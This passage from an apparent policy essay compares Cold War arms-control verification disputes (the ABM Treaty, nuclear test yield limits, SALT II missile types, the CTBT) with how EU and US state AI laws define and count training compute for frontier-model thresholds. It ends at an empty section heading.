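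In July 1993 President Bill Clinton's administration informed the Senate that the narrow interpretation was correct. The position changed because a new president had been elected. The change required no new treaty or concession from Moscow, and it did not follow from new evidence about 1972, since most of the evidence had been available for years. It was easy to make because the programme had changed and the government no longer planned to use the right it was giving up. That May the Pentagon had replaced the SDI organization with the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, which concentrated on shorter-range missiles and ground-based defences.

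### What the Standing Consultative Commission could do

The treaty had provided for a Standing Consultative Commission where the two governments could settle such disputes. Each sent a commissioner, a deputy and supporting experts. The commission met every spring and autumn and kept its discussions secret. It had no judge and could not rule against either government, so it reached a decision only when both agreed.

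That was often enough in the 1970s. The commission worked out how each side would dismantle weapons so that the other's satellites could see the result. The Americans once suspected that the Soviets were building missile silos forbidden by the 1972 agreement on offensive weapons. The Soviets explained that the structures were command posts and later laid out their parts for American satellites to photograph.

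The Americans also complained that the Soviets were operating air-defence radars during missile tests at Sary Shagan. The Soviets stopped soon afterwards, and the dispute led to the 1978 statement on what "tested in an ABM mode" meant. As late as 1982 the American government reported that, in every case it had raised, the activity had stopped or further information had eased its concern.

Weinberger took a very different view three years later, calling the commission an "Orwellian memory-hole" for American complaints. The Krasnoyarsk radar gave him good grounds. The Americans raised it in the commission in the autumn of 1983, and the Soviets answered with the story that it was for tracking satellites. The commission could not send inspectors to check this or impose a penalty. Its secrecy allowed a government to correct a mistake without embarrassment, but also made it easier to stall. Soviet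 leaders had the radar dismantled because they changed their policy and wanted better relations with Washington.

Critics went too far when they treated this as proof that the commission was useless, because it had dealt well with ambiguous cases in which neither government badly wanted to continue the disputed activity. In one such case, the Soviets let American inspectors examine the radar parts at Gomel in December 1987, denied any violation, and destroyed the parts the following winter. That left nothing at Gomel to dispute, although the Bush administration still maintained in 1990 that the Soviets had broken the treaty.

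### The 1997 line between theatre and strategic defences

The commission's last large task came from a change in technology. Iraq's missile attacks in the Gulf War of 1991 increased interest in theatre defences, which protect troops or a region from shorter-range missiles. The ABM Treaty permitted these but did not define the speed or range at which a missile counted as "strategic". Article VI also forbade making a theatre system able to stop strategic missiles. Spring noted that some newer theatre missiles flew much like strategic ones. An effective defence against them might therefore be illegal, including THAAD, which the US Army was developing.

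Speed offered a way to separate the two kinds. A ballistic missile needs to reach about 5 kilometres per second to fly 3,500 kilometres, and about 7 to fly 10,000. On 26 September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements on this basis in New York:

| | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the interceptor | Up to 3 km per second | Above 3 km per second |
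| Top speed of targets in tests | 5 km per second | 5 km per second |
| Longest range of targets in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Result if tests stay within the limits | The system complies with the treaty | No automatic answer |

The second statement also banned developing, testing and deploying theatre interceptors in space, and space-based devices using other physical principles that could replace them. The parties thus stated in one sentence, for theatre defences, what the 1972 drafters had left readers to piece together from Article V and Agreed Statement D.

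The rules in the last row of the table left a gap. Russia had wanted limits on the faster interceptors themselves, but the United States had refused, so each government would judge whether its own fast systems complied. A rival could track a test and measure the target's speed, but it could not tell from the test whether an interceptor that had hit only slow targets might also be able to hit a faster one. The numerical limits resolved the easier cases, but the two governments could still dispute whether the fastest interceptors, which worried Russia most, complied with the treaty.

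The statements also reopened the dispute over the Senate's role. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinton is Bypassing the Senate on the ABM Treaty* accused Clinton of using "agreed statements" in the commission because they did not need the Senate's consent. Congress had already passed a law, quoted by the Heritage Foundation, that prevented any agreement that would "substantively modify" the treaty from binding the United States unless the president used the treaty-making power. In the defence act for 1996, Congress had also barred spending to implement a demarcation agreement unless the agreement met set standards or Congress approved it.

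The defenders of the Senate's powers in 1987 were mostly supporters of the ABM Treaty, but in the 1990s they were mostly its critics. Each side's view of the Constitution followed its view of missile defence fairly closely. Clinton never submitted the 1997 statements to the Senate. Russia approved them in 2000, but they did not take effect without American ratification.

### Withdrawal

By 2000 the main dispute had shifted from the treaty's wording to whether to amend it. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology *ABM Treaty*, the Clinton administration told Russia that January that its planned national missile defence would violate the treaty. The administration asked for an amendment to allow a site in Alaska with up to 100 interceptors. Both governments understood the prohibition in the same way, but Russia did not agree to change it.

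President George W. Bush wanted a larger programme and was less attached to the treaty. In July 2001 the Pentagon's compliance lawyers reported that planned work could soon break it. They pointed to construction in Alaska, the use of ships' radars to track long-range targets, and a test that would combine ABM radars with other radars. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, promised to postpone or change any test that would violate the treaty.

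The test plans also included a laser carried by an aircraft. Because the laser was air-based and relied on other physical principles, it belonged to the class of weapons that lawyers had argued over in 1985. The Bush administration left the treaty instead of reviving the broad interpretation, which would have been of little use because it could not have permitted interceptors in Alaska or on ships.

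Article XV allowed either party to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, after talks with President Vladimir Putin failed to produce an agreement. Putin called the decision a "mistake" but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia withdrew from START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never taken effect.

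Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, arguing that a president could not end a treaty without Congress. A federal judge dismissed the case that December without deciding that question. According to NTI, Wolfowitz had announced the day after the treaty ended that the United States would build interceptor silos in Alaska by 2004 and begin deploying interceptors at sea.

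## Whether numbers and stricter definitions prevent disputes: nuclear tests and missile types, 1974 to 2026

Most of the trouble with the ABM Treaty came from words such as "component" and "currently", so a natural remedy is to use numbers instead. The parties tried this in 1997, in statements that used speed to separate two kinds of missile defence, but the statements never took effect. The drafters of a proposed AI treaty now argue that numerical caps prevent disputes. Agreements on nuclear tests and missile types provide better evidence than the 1997 statements, because governments had to apply them for years to rivals they distrusted.

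### The 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the head of the arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Henry Kissinger raised the figure after learning overnight that James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits, so the choice of 150 probably had more to do with leaving American weapons designers room to work than with verification.

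The limit still depended on a few words. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), both countries define a kiloton as 10^12 calories of explosive energy. But they count only the energy that a bomb releases promptly, and no precise definition of "prompt" seems to exist. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments reached an understanding that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations. The understanding gave no figure for "slight", but it allowed either side to ask for consultations.

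Both governments said they would observe the limit from 1976, but the Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Senators hesitated partly because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields. The delay kept the Americans from getting data that would have improved those measurements, because the two sides had promised to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests only after ratification.

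### Turning a seismic wave into a yield

A seismic station outside the Soviet Union could not measure a bomb's energy directly. It recorded the movement of the ground, and in the 1970s American analysts relied on P waves, which travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air and arrive first. From each recording they calculated a magnitude:

m = log₁₀(A/T) + C

Here A is the size of the largest early swing in nanometres, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and C corrects for the distance between the explosion and the station. Analysts averaged the results from many stations, then converted the average to a yield W, in kilotons, with a formula of this type:

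m = a + b·log₁₀W + bias correction

The US government worked out a and b from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and kept the values secret.

The dispute was over the bias correction. Nevada lies above unusually hot rock, which absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the wave strongly. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan, and an analyst who treats the site like Nevada will overestimate the yield. The Americans had seen this with Longshot, an 80-kiloton explosion they set off on an Alaskan island in 1965, for which the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

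Cooperation between Russian and American seismologists later produced a published formula for each site. The National Academies' *Seismic Magnitudes and Source Strengths* gives them as:

- Nevada: m = 3.87 + 0.86·log₁₀W
- Eastern Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.77·log₁₀W

Suppose stations measure a Soviet test at magnitude 6.1. The Nevada formula gives log₁₀W = (6.1 − 3.87) / 0.86 = 2.59, so the yield W is about 390 kilotons, a gross violation. The Kazakhstan formula gives log₁₀W = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.77 = 2.14, or about 139 kilotons, which is legal. The 390-kiloton estimate is beyond the yields the Nevada formula was meant for, but most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the different geology of the sites.

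An analyst can also subtract a correction from the magnitude before applying the Nevada formula. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues, whose figures the Office of Technology Assessment published, used a correction of 0.35. The table shows results for the same test with the full correction and with half of it. These results are only illustrative, since the official constants were secret.

| Correction subtracted from magnitude 6.1 | Estimated yield |
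|---|---|
| None | 390 kilotons |
| 0.175 | 245 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 153 kilotons |

The American government chose something like the middle row. In 1976 the Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields well above the limit, and the Carter administration protested privately to Moscow. The centre's scientific panel agreed in 1977 that a correction was needed, but recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine attribute this to caution, because a small correction made it unlikely that an illegal test would look legal. It also made a legal test near the limit likely to look illegal.

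If the Americans corrected too much and the Soviets knew it, the Soviets could test somewhat above the limit without anyone noticing. Choosing the size of the correction therefore meant choosing which mistake to risk, and that was partly a political decision.

### The charge of "likely" violations

In January 1984 the Reagan administration found that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely" violation of the treaty. *NSDD 161*, a classified White House directive, confirmed the finding a year later but said that the pattern of Soviet testing was ambiguous and that "verification uncertainties" continued.

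Some public claims went much further. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* put the Soviet test of 14 September 1980 at between 320 and 640 kilotons, while Sykes and colleagues estimated 150. Under the Kazakhstan formula, a 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 6.13, which the Nevada formula converts to about 420 kilotons, within the magazine's range. The magazine's sources may have used the Nevada formula for a test in Kazakhstan.

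Random error caused a separate problem. Officials described the American method as accurate to a "factor of 2", which means that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told the Senate in 1987 that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called such statements misleading. A 300-kiloton explosion has less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and the chance of this happening twice in a row is about 1 in 1,600, so a state could not rely on random error to hide such violations. Random error could also make a compliant state appear to cheat. If it conducted 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, there is a 92% chance that at least one would measure 225 or more.

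The office therefore looked at the whole pattern of testing. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, as did about as many American tests under the same method. Sykes and colleagues' estimates for the six largest Soviet explosions in eastern Kazakhstan from 1976 to 1986 averaged 153 kilotons from P waves alone, and 150 with the available surface-wave data included. The highest single estimate was 176, or 161 with surface waves. The office compared the 150-kiloton limit to a speed limit, where police allow drivers a margin for error, and suggested that an estimate would have to reach 180 or 190 kilotons before a violation became likely.

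The other argument for a violation was that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had grown about two years after the treaty's signing, which suggested that the Soviets had kept to the limit at first and then exceeded it. But they may have moved their big tests there from their Arctic site. They also agreed to let the Americans calibrate the Kazakhstan site, which they probably would have refused if they had been cheating, because calibration would have exposed past violations as well as future ones. On balance the evidence favoured Soviet compliance, although in 1988 the size of the bias was still an indirect estimate.

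### Measuring each other's bombs

The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions at the test site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed the system was accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismology could do as well if each side calibrated its test site with explosions of known yield and analysts combined several types of seismic wave. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z). When K is 2, two methods give a combined factor of about 1.6 and three give about 1.5. Combining methods reduces only random error, so calibration was needed to correct the bias.

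In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear test at the other's site. According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, the CORRTEX system measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. American officials insisted that the true yield was below 150, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. The CORRTEX reading was within the system's stated error, so it did not show a violation, and slightly high readings of Soviet tests should have been treated the same way.

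But the experiment did help with the bias. The National Academies credit it with validating yield formulas that researchers had worked out earlier for the two sites. In 1989 a Soviet journal also published the yields of many past tests. For four of them, signals at a Norwegian station matched the published yields to within a factor of 1.3.

The dispute then faded without either government admitting a mistake. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and wrote that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. A new protocol gave each side the right to take measurements on site when the other planned a test above 50 kilotons. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty that September.

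Van der Vink and Paine think the argument about accuracy was largely a way to put off a complete ban on testing. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had sued the government for test data, so their account is not neutral. But they quote Frank Gaffney, an opponent of a test ban who had just left the Pentagon. He wrote in 1988 that some officials saw the limitations of CORRTEX as "virtues", because discussing it used up time.

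### The SS-25 and the 5% rule

SALT II, a treaty on long-range missiles and bombers that the superpowers signed in 1979, used a numerical threshold to help distinguish new missiles from improved versions of existing ones. Each side could flight-test and deploy only one "new type" of land-based intercontinental missile, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), but both wanted to keep improving the missiles they had. A missile counted as new if it had a different number of stages or type of propellant from the older one, or if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%. Throw-weight is the weight of the payload, including warheads, decoys and the equipment that aims and releases them.

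In 1982 the Soviets began testing the SS-24, which they declared as their one new type. They then tested a smaller missile, the SS-25, and described it as a modernized version of the 1960s SS-13. The Americans answered that its throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by more than 5%, and the Soviets replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13. Both governments accepted the 5% limit but disagreed about the missiles' throw-weights, and the treaty contained no agreed list of them. If the SS-13's throw-weight was 1,000 kilograms, for example, the margin was 50 kilograms, and an analyst who knew each missile's throw-weight only to within 10% could not tell whether the SS-25 exceeded the limit.

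The best outside source for such figures was telemetry, the radio signals that carry data such as a missile's acceleration and fuel use during a test flight. An analyst who knows an engine's thrust can use the acceleration to calculate the mass it is pushing. The Soviets encrypted much of this data. SALT II allowed encryption unless it impeded verification, so the Americans could enforce a precise margin only if they won the argument over what "impede" meant.

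In 1986 President Reagan maintained that Soviet encryption impeded verification. The Soviets had asked which signals the Americans needed, but the Americans would not say, because that would have revealed what their intelligence services could intercept. Pike and Rich (1984), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, had reported that the Soviets were offering to resolve the matter. The Standing Consultative Commission was the obvious place to do so, but Everard, in *The SCC and the First Reagan Administration*, finds that the administration gave the commission a much smaller role than before and that public accusations of cheating made useful discussion harder.

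Reagan called the SS-25 "a forbidden second new" type and named it alongside the Krasnoyarsk radar. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recounts that he cited the missile when he abandoned SALT II in 1986. The Senate had never approved the treaty.

Reagan was probably right about the SS-25. In 1991, Moscow declared throw-weights for the START treaty of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25. START had its own method of calculating throw-weight, so the comparison is inexact, but a difference of two-thirds is far larger than SALT II's 5% margin. START required each side to list such figures for every type of missile and, with few exceptions, to broadcast its telemetry without encryption and hand over recordings. Its negotiators kept the idea of a numerical margin and added the agreed data that SALT II had lacked.

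### A ban on explosions without a definition

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans every "nuclear explosion" but, as Small Wars Journal (2026) notes, does not clearly define the term. The omission was deliberate on the American side. The Clinton administration told the Senate in 1997 that it had thought a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems.

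The missing definition matters because weapons scientists run experiments that release very little nuclear energy. Until 1995 the United States called its low-yield explosions "experiments". That year it adopted a zero-yield policy, and it reads the CTBT as setting the same limit.

Under the zero-yield reading, an experiment is legal if it is subcritical, meaning that each generation of splitting atoms causes fewer splits than the one before. If each generation is 10% smaller than the last, 1,000 initial splits lead to a total of about 10,000 before the reaction dies out. If each is 10% larger, the hundredth generation alone contains almost 14 million. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026) explains that "hydronuclear" experiments are supercritical and so break the ban, even though their yields can be tiny. The term "zero" is slightly misleading, because subcritical experiments also split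 some atoms. The legal limit is the point where the reaction's physical behaviour changes, which scientists in the tunnel can measure but distant seismologists often can't.

The United States has accused Russia and China of crossing this line with tests that Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) describes as "nearly undetectable". In 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard, which Moscow denied. When Russia's parliament approved the treaty in 2000, Russian officials said that it prohibited hydronuclear tests. On the public record, the two governments agree on what the treaty means but dispute whether Russia has complied. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

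In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and soon afterwards told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that Russia and China were testing secretly. Both governments denied it. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said the planned American tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Trump's wording was again open to dispute, because it allows small nuclear explosions if one believes the accusations but only subcritical experiments if one believes the denials.

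### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, made a much more specific charge at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (TWZ, 2026) quotes him as saying that China had conducted a "yield-producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020 and had used a method called decoupling to hide its activities. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) adds that the American government believed China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. Chinese officials called the claims fabrications. *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* (Batool, 2026) reports that the organization that runs the treaty's monitoring network also rejected the charge, saying the network had detected no event consistent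 with a nuclear weapon test at that time.

The lack of a detection by the network is weaker evidence than it seems, because a test can be decoupled, meaning set off in a large underground chamber so that much less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment assumed that decoupling could make a seismic signal 70 times smaller, which lowers the magnitude by log₁₀70, or about 1.85. By the Kazakhstan formula, a 300-ton explosion would normally register about 4.0. Full decoupling would reduce that to about 2.2, which would be easy to mistake for a small earthquake or a mining blast. Sensors have improved since then, and decoupling works less well at high frequencies. Even so, a state that tested this way might leave much the same seismic record as if it had not tested.

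The American evidence is hard for outsiders to judge. A State Department report of June 2020, quoted by TWZ, had expressed only "concerns" about China, based on digging at its Lop Nur test site, its use of explosive containment chambers and gaps in the data from its monitoring stations. Kurdistan24's *U.S. Alleges China Conducted Secret Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Pact Expires*, citing the Washington Post, says two officials thought DiNanno was probably referring to internal accounts of low-yield activity. PISM (2026), a Polish foreign policy institute, infers that the intelligence agencies were confident, because members of Congress with access to their assessments had not disputed them. This is weak evidence, since those members can say little in public about secret material.

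The accusation also came at a convenient time for Washington. DiNanno made it in the week that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired, while Washington was pressing for new agreements that would include China, as the Washington Examiner's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing* notes. The timing may explain why the charge became public then, but it isn't evidence of what happened at Lop Nur. PISM thinks the passage of time and lack of on-site inspections make the matter hard to settle objectively. The CTBT provides for such inspections only once it is in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

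A limit of zero is stricter than a limit of 150 kilotons, but it is much harder to check. The tests that the superpowers argued about in the 1980s were announced or easy to detect, so they only had to agree on the size. With a limit of zero, they would first have to find out whether an explosion took place.

The numbers did prevent one kind of dispute. Nobody in the 1980s claimed that a 300-kiloton test was legal, or that a missile with two-thirds more throw-weight was still the same type. Governments argued about how big the bomb or missile was, which a cable in a borehole or unencrypted telemetry could help them measure, whereas no measurement could have settled what the ABM Treaty meant by "currently consisting of". But each side needed the other's cooperation to take these measurements, and the superpowers took 14 years to arrange it for nuclear tests and 12 for missiles.

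## How AI laws have defined a training run, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and three American states have used the amount of computation in training to decide which AI models to regulate, mainly with thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The superpowers similarly used a 150-kiloton threshold to limit nuclear tests. There was a little doubt about which energy counted toward that limit, and there is much more about which calculations count toward a FLOP threshold. Developers also count their own FLOP, whereas each superpower could estimate its rival's yields from abroad.

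### The first American thresholds

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Under the order, companies had to report to the government on powerful models, provisionally identified as those that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

The threshold did not mention fine-tuning or any other stage. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. In ordinary speech both stages are training, and together they exceed the threshold. But the developer could argue that the model was already "trained" when pretraining ended and that the later work only modified it. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left the question unanswered.

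California's legislators tried to deal with fine-tuning in a 2024 bill, SB 1047. The bill defined fine-tuning as "adjusting the model weights of a trained model by exposing it to additional data", according to *SB 1047*, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. By August 2024 the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements* (2024).

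Under the California Legislature's bill, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, a copy fine-tuned below that limit remained a "derivative" of the original, as did a copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning".

The separate limit left a gap because it applied only to models that were already covered. A developer could pretrain a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tune it with another 9 × 10^25, and argue that neither test applied. A regulator could reply that fine-tuning is a kind of training, so the two amounts should be added. The developer would have had the better argument, because the drafters had written a separate rule for fine-tuning. It was also unclear whether reinforcement learning counted as fine-tuning, because the model learns from scores on its own outputs, which may or may not be "additional data".

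Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. He then convened a group of experts to propose a different approach, according to the same committee's analysis of the next bill, *SB 53* (2025).

### The European Union's cumulative count

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". These providers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations.

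The word "cumulative" means that the provider has to add the stages together, a point Biden's order left open. According to Recital 111, in the act's preamble, the total covers methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". A recital guides interpretation but does not create a duty by itself. Unlike "currently consisting of" in the ABM Treaty, "such as" plainly introduces examples, so a provider can't argue that reinforcement learning is exempt because the recital does not name it.

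Other words are less certain. "Intended" makes the count depend on purpose, as "deliberate" did in the dispute over missile silo shelters. A provider might leave out training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, arguing that it was not meant to make the model more capable. "Prior to deployment" similarly leaves unclear whether training that continues after release counts. The act also refers only to floating-point operations, while Biden's order and the later state laws add integer operations. A developer that found a way to train a large model mostly in integer arithmetic could argue that the European threshold did not apply.

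### What the European Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the "large pre-training run" in a footnote as the "foundational training run conducted on a large amount of data" to build general capabilities. A model's lifecycle begins with this run, after any smaller experimental runs, and includes everything the provider later does to the model. A provider therefore can't restart the compute count by retraining a model and calling the result new. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the guidelines clarify a working paper from that April by stating that the compute test for creating a new model applies only when a different company modifies an existing one.

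The general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including anything that directly updates its parameters. Safety training updates the parameters, so it counts. The Commission also tells providers to monitor their total compute throughout the model's lifecycle, which suggests that training after release counts too, although the recital mentions only the period before deployment.

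If a provider trains on synthetic data that is not public, it must count the work of generating that data, including samples it threw away. A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 counts all 100. But it need not count the computation for:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it
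- training the teacher model used in distillation
- training reward models, which score outputs during reinforcement learning

Some of these distinctions are hard to justify. Suppose a provider has a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 2 × 10^24 to train a second one. If the second model starts from a copy of the first one's weights, the provider must count both amounts, and the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold. If the provider instead trains the second model from scratch on the first one's answers, it leaves out the 9 × 10^24, so the second model stays below the threshold unless generating the answers took another 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines give no reason for treating the two cases differently.

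They exclude public synthetic data on the grounds that a provider may be unable to tell it from other public data. That reason makes sense for a company that collected the data from the internet, but less so for the company that generated it, which could apparently lower its total by publishing the data.

Lawyers have already read the distillation rule in opposite ways. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) advised that distilled versions must take the original model's FLOP into account, which is hard to reconcile with the list of exclusions.

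#### Two ways of estimating the total

The guidelines offer providers two methods. One starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the total in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed actually achieved. The other starts from the model and works for many large language models:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well over the European threshold but about a third of the American ones.

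The hardware method depends heavily on U. In one example the Commission assumes 50%. If the chips achieved only 35%, the estimate would be more than 40% too high. Providers may use any method if they believe the true figure is within 30% of the one they report. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, slightly more than the threshold. This margin is tighter than the "factor of 2" in American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests, but the regulated company makes the estimate and holds most of the evidence.

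#### When another company modifies the model

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's computation, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The Commission thought few modifications would reach this level in 2025 but expected more to do so later.

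This rule can leave nobody responsible. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 is above the systemic-risk threshold, but neither company has to notify the Commission, because the first stayed below the threshold and the second used less than a third of the first company's compute. The one-third rule is only indicative, and the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, so it could deal with such cases individually.

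The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, a year after the original. The date may be an error, or the Commission may have revised some of these details.

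### California, New York and Illinois

Newsom signed California's second attempt, *California Senate Bill 53*, on 29 September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The total "shall include" the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. This closes the gap in SB 1047, since two stages of 9 × 10^25 operations now add up to a frontier model. But the law does not define "training run" or "material modifications", and it does not mention synthetic data or distillation.

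Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^25 operations to generate synthetic data and 8 × 10^25 to train a new model on it. If generating the data counts, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. If it does not count, the model is below the threshold.

A regulator would argue that "include" introduces an incomplete list and that the developer generated the data solely to train the model. The developer would reply that everything on the list changes the model itself, while generating data does not. It could add that California's drafters left out data generation even though the EU had named it a year earlier. The developer's reading seems somewhat stronger, but both are plausible.

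There is also some doubt about who counts as a "frontier developer". SB 53 applies the term to a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that lightly fine-tunes another firm's frontier model has not used that much itself, so it is probably not covered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads New York's similar wording as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models. That reading leaves open whether a company that substantially retrains another company's model is covered.

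#### New York's deleted distillation clause

New York's legislature used a different definition in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. The act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also covered any model made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model, if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. This directly addressed the objection that a developer could put much of a large model's ability into a small one below the threshold.

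The clause would also have led to disputes. It defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This definition would have excluded a student model as large as its teacher, and arguably one trained by reinforcement learning on the teacher's scores. Lawyers could have argued over how similar the two models' capabilities had to be. The cost test covered only the "final training run", which was also undefined, and relied on the developer's own reasonable assessment.

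According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, then signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original article and replaced it with one that uses California's definition almost word for word. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendments removed both the distillation clause and the cost threshold. A National Law Review summary describes both as part of the law because it was written before the amendments passed.

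In New York, a distilled model is therefore a frontier model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations. A regulator who wanted to count the teacher model's training toward that total would have to explain why legislators wrote a distillation rule and then deleted it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's new AI office can issue rules to implement it. Those rules could explain what "material modifications" means, but a rule that restored the distillation clause would be easy to challenge.

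In August 2026 four U.S. senators introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), which would stop foreign adversaries from extracting the features of closed American models. The bill would cover distillation based on whose model a developer copied, whereas the state laws apply based on how much computation the developer used.

#### Audits in Illinois

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's threshold and list of stages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard because developers release their models across the country.

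Illinois also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but its job is to check whether the developer has followed the rules for frontier developers. A company that calculates that its model took 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier developer by its own count, and so has no duty under the act to hire an auditor. The audits therefore do little to test a company's claim that it falls below the threshold, which is the claim most likely to cause a dispute.

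### The definitions compared

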